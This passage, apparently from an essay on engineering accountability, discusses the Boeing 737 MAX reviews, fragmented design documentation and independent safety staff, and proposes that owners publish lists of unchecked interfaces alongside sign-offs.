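The owner of the whole artifact needs good information and the power to act on it. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot and test pilots to judge how changes fitted together, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted that these pilots could learn enough from the scattered documents. Its members recommended that the FAA reject descriptions of a function that are split among several documents. They also wanted manufacturers to have safety staff who are independent of the designers but able to influence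 the design. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the independent board of safety, systems and flight-test experts that the FAA appointed after the crashes to evaluate the redesigned flight controls.

The owner of the whole artifact can still miss things, and a list of interfaces can leave out an important one. But the owner can publish a list of unchecked interfaces and untested assumptions alongside the sign-offs for the fragments. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the artifact could then see what those sign-offs do not cover.
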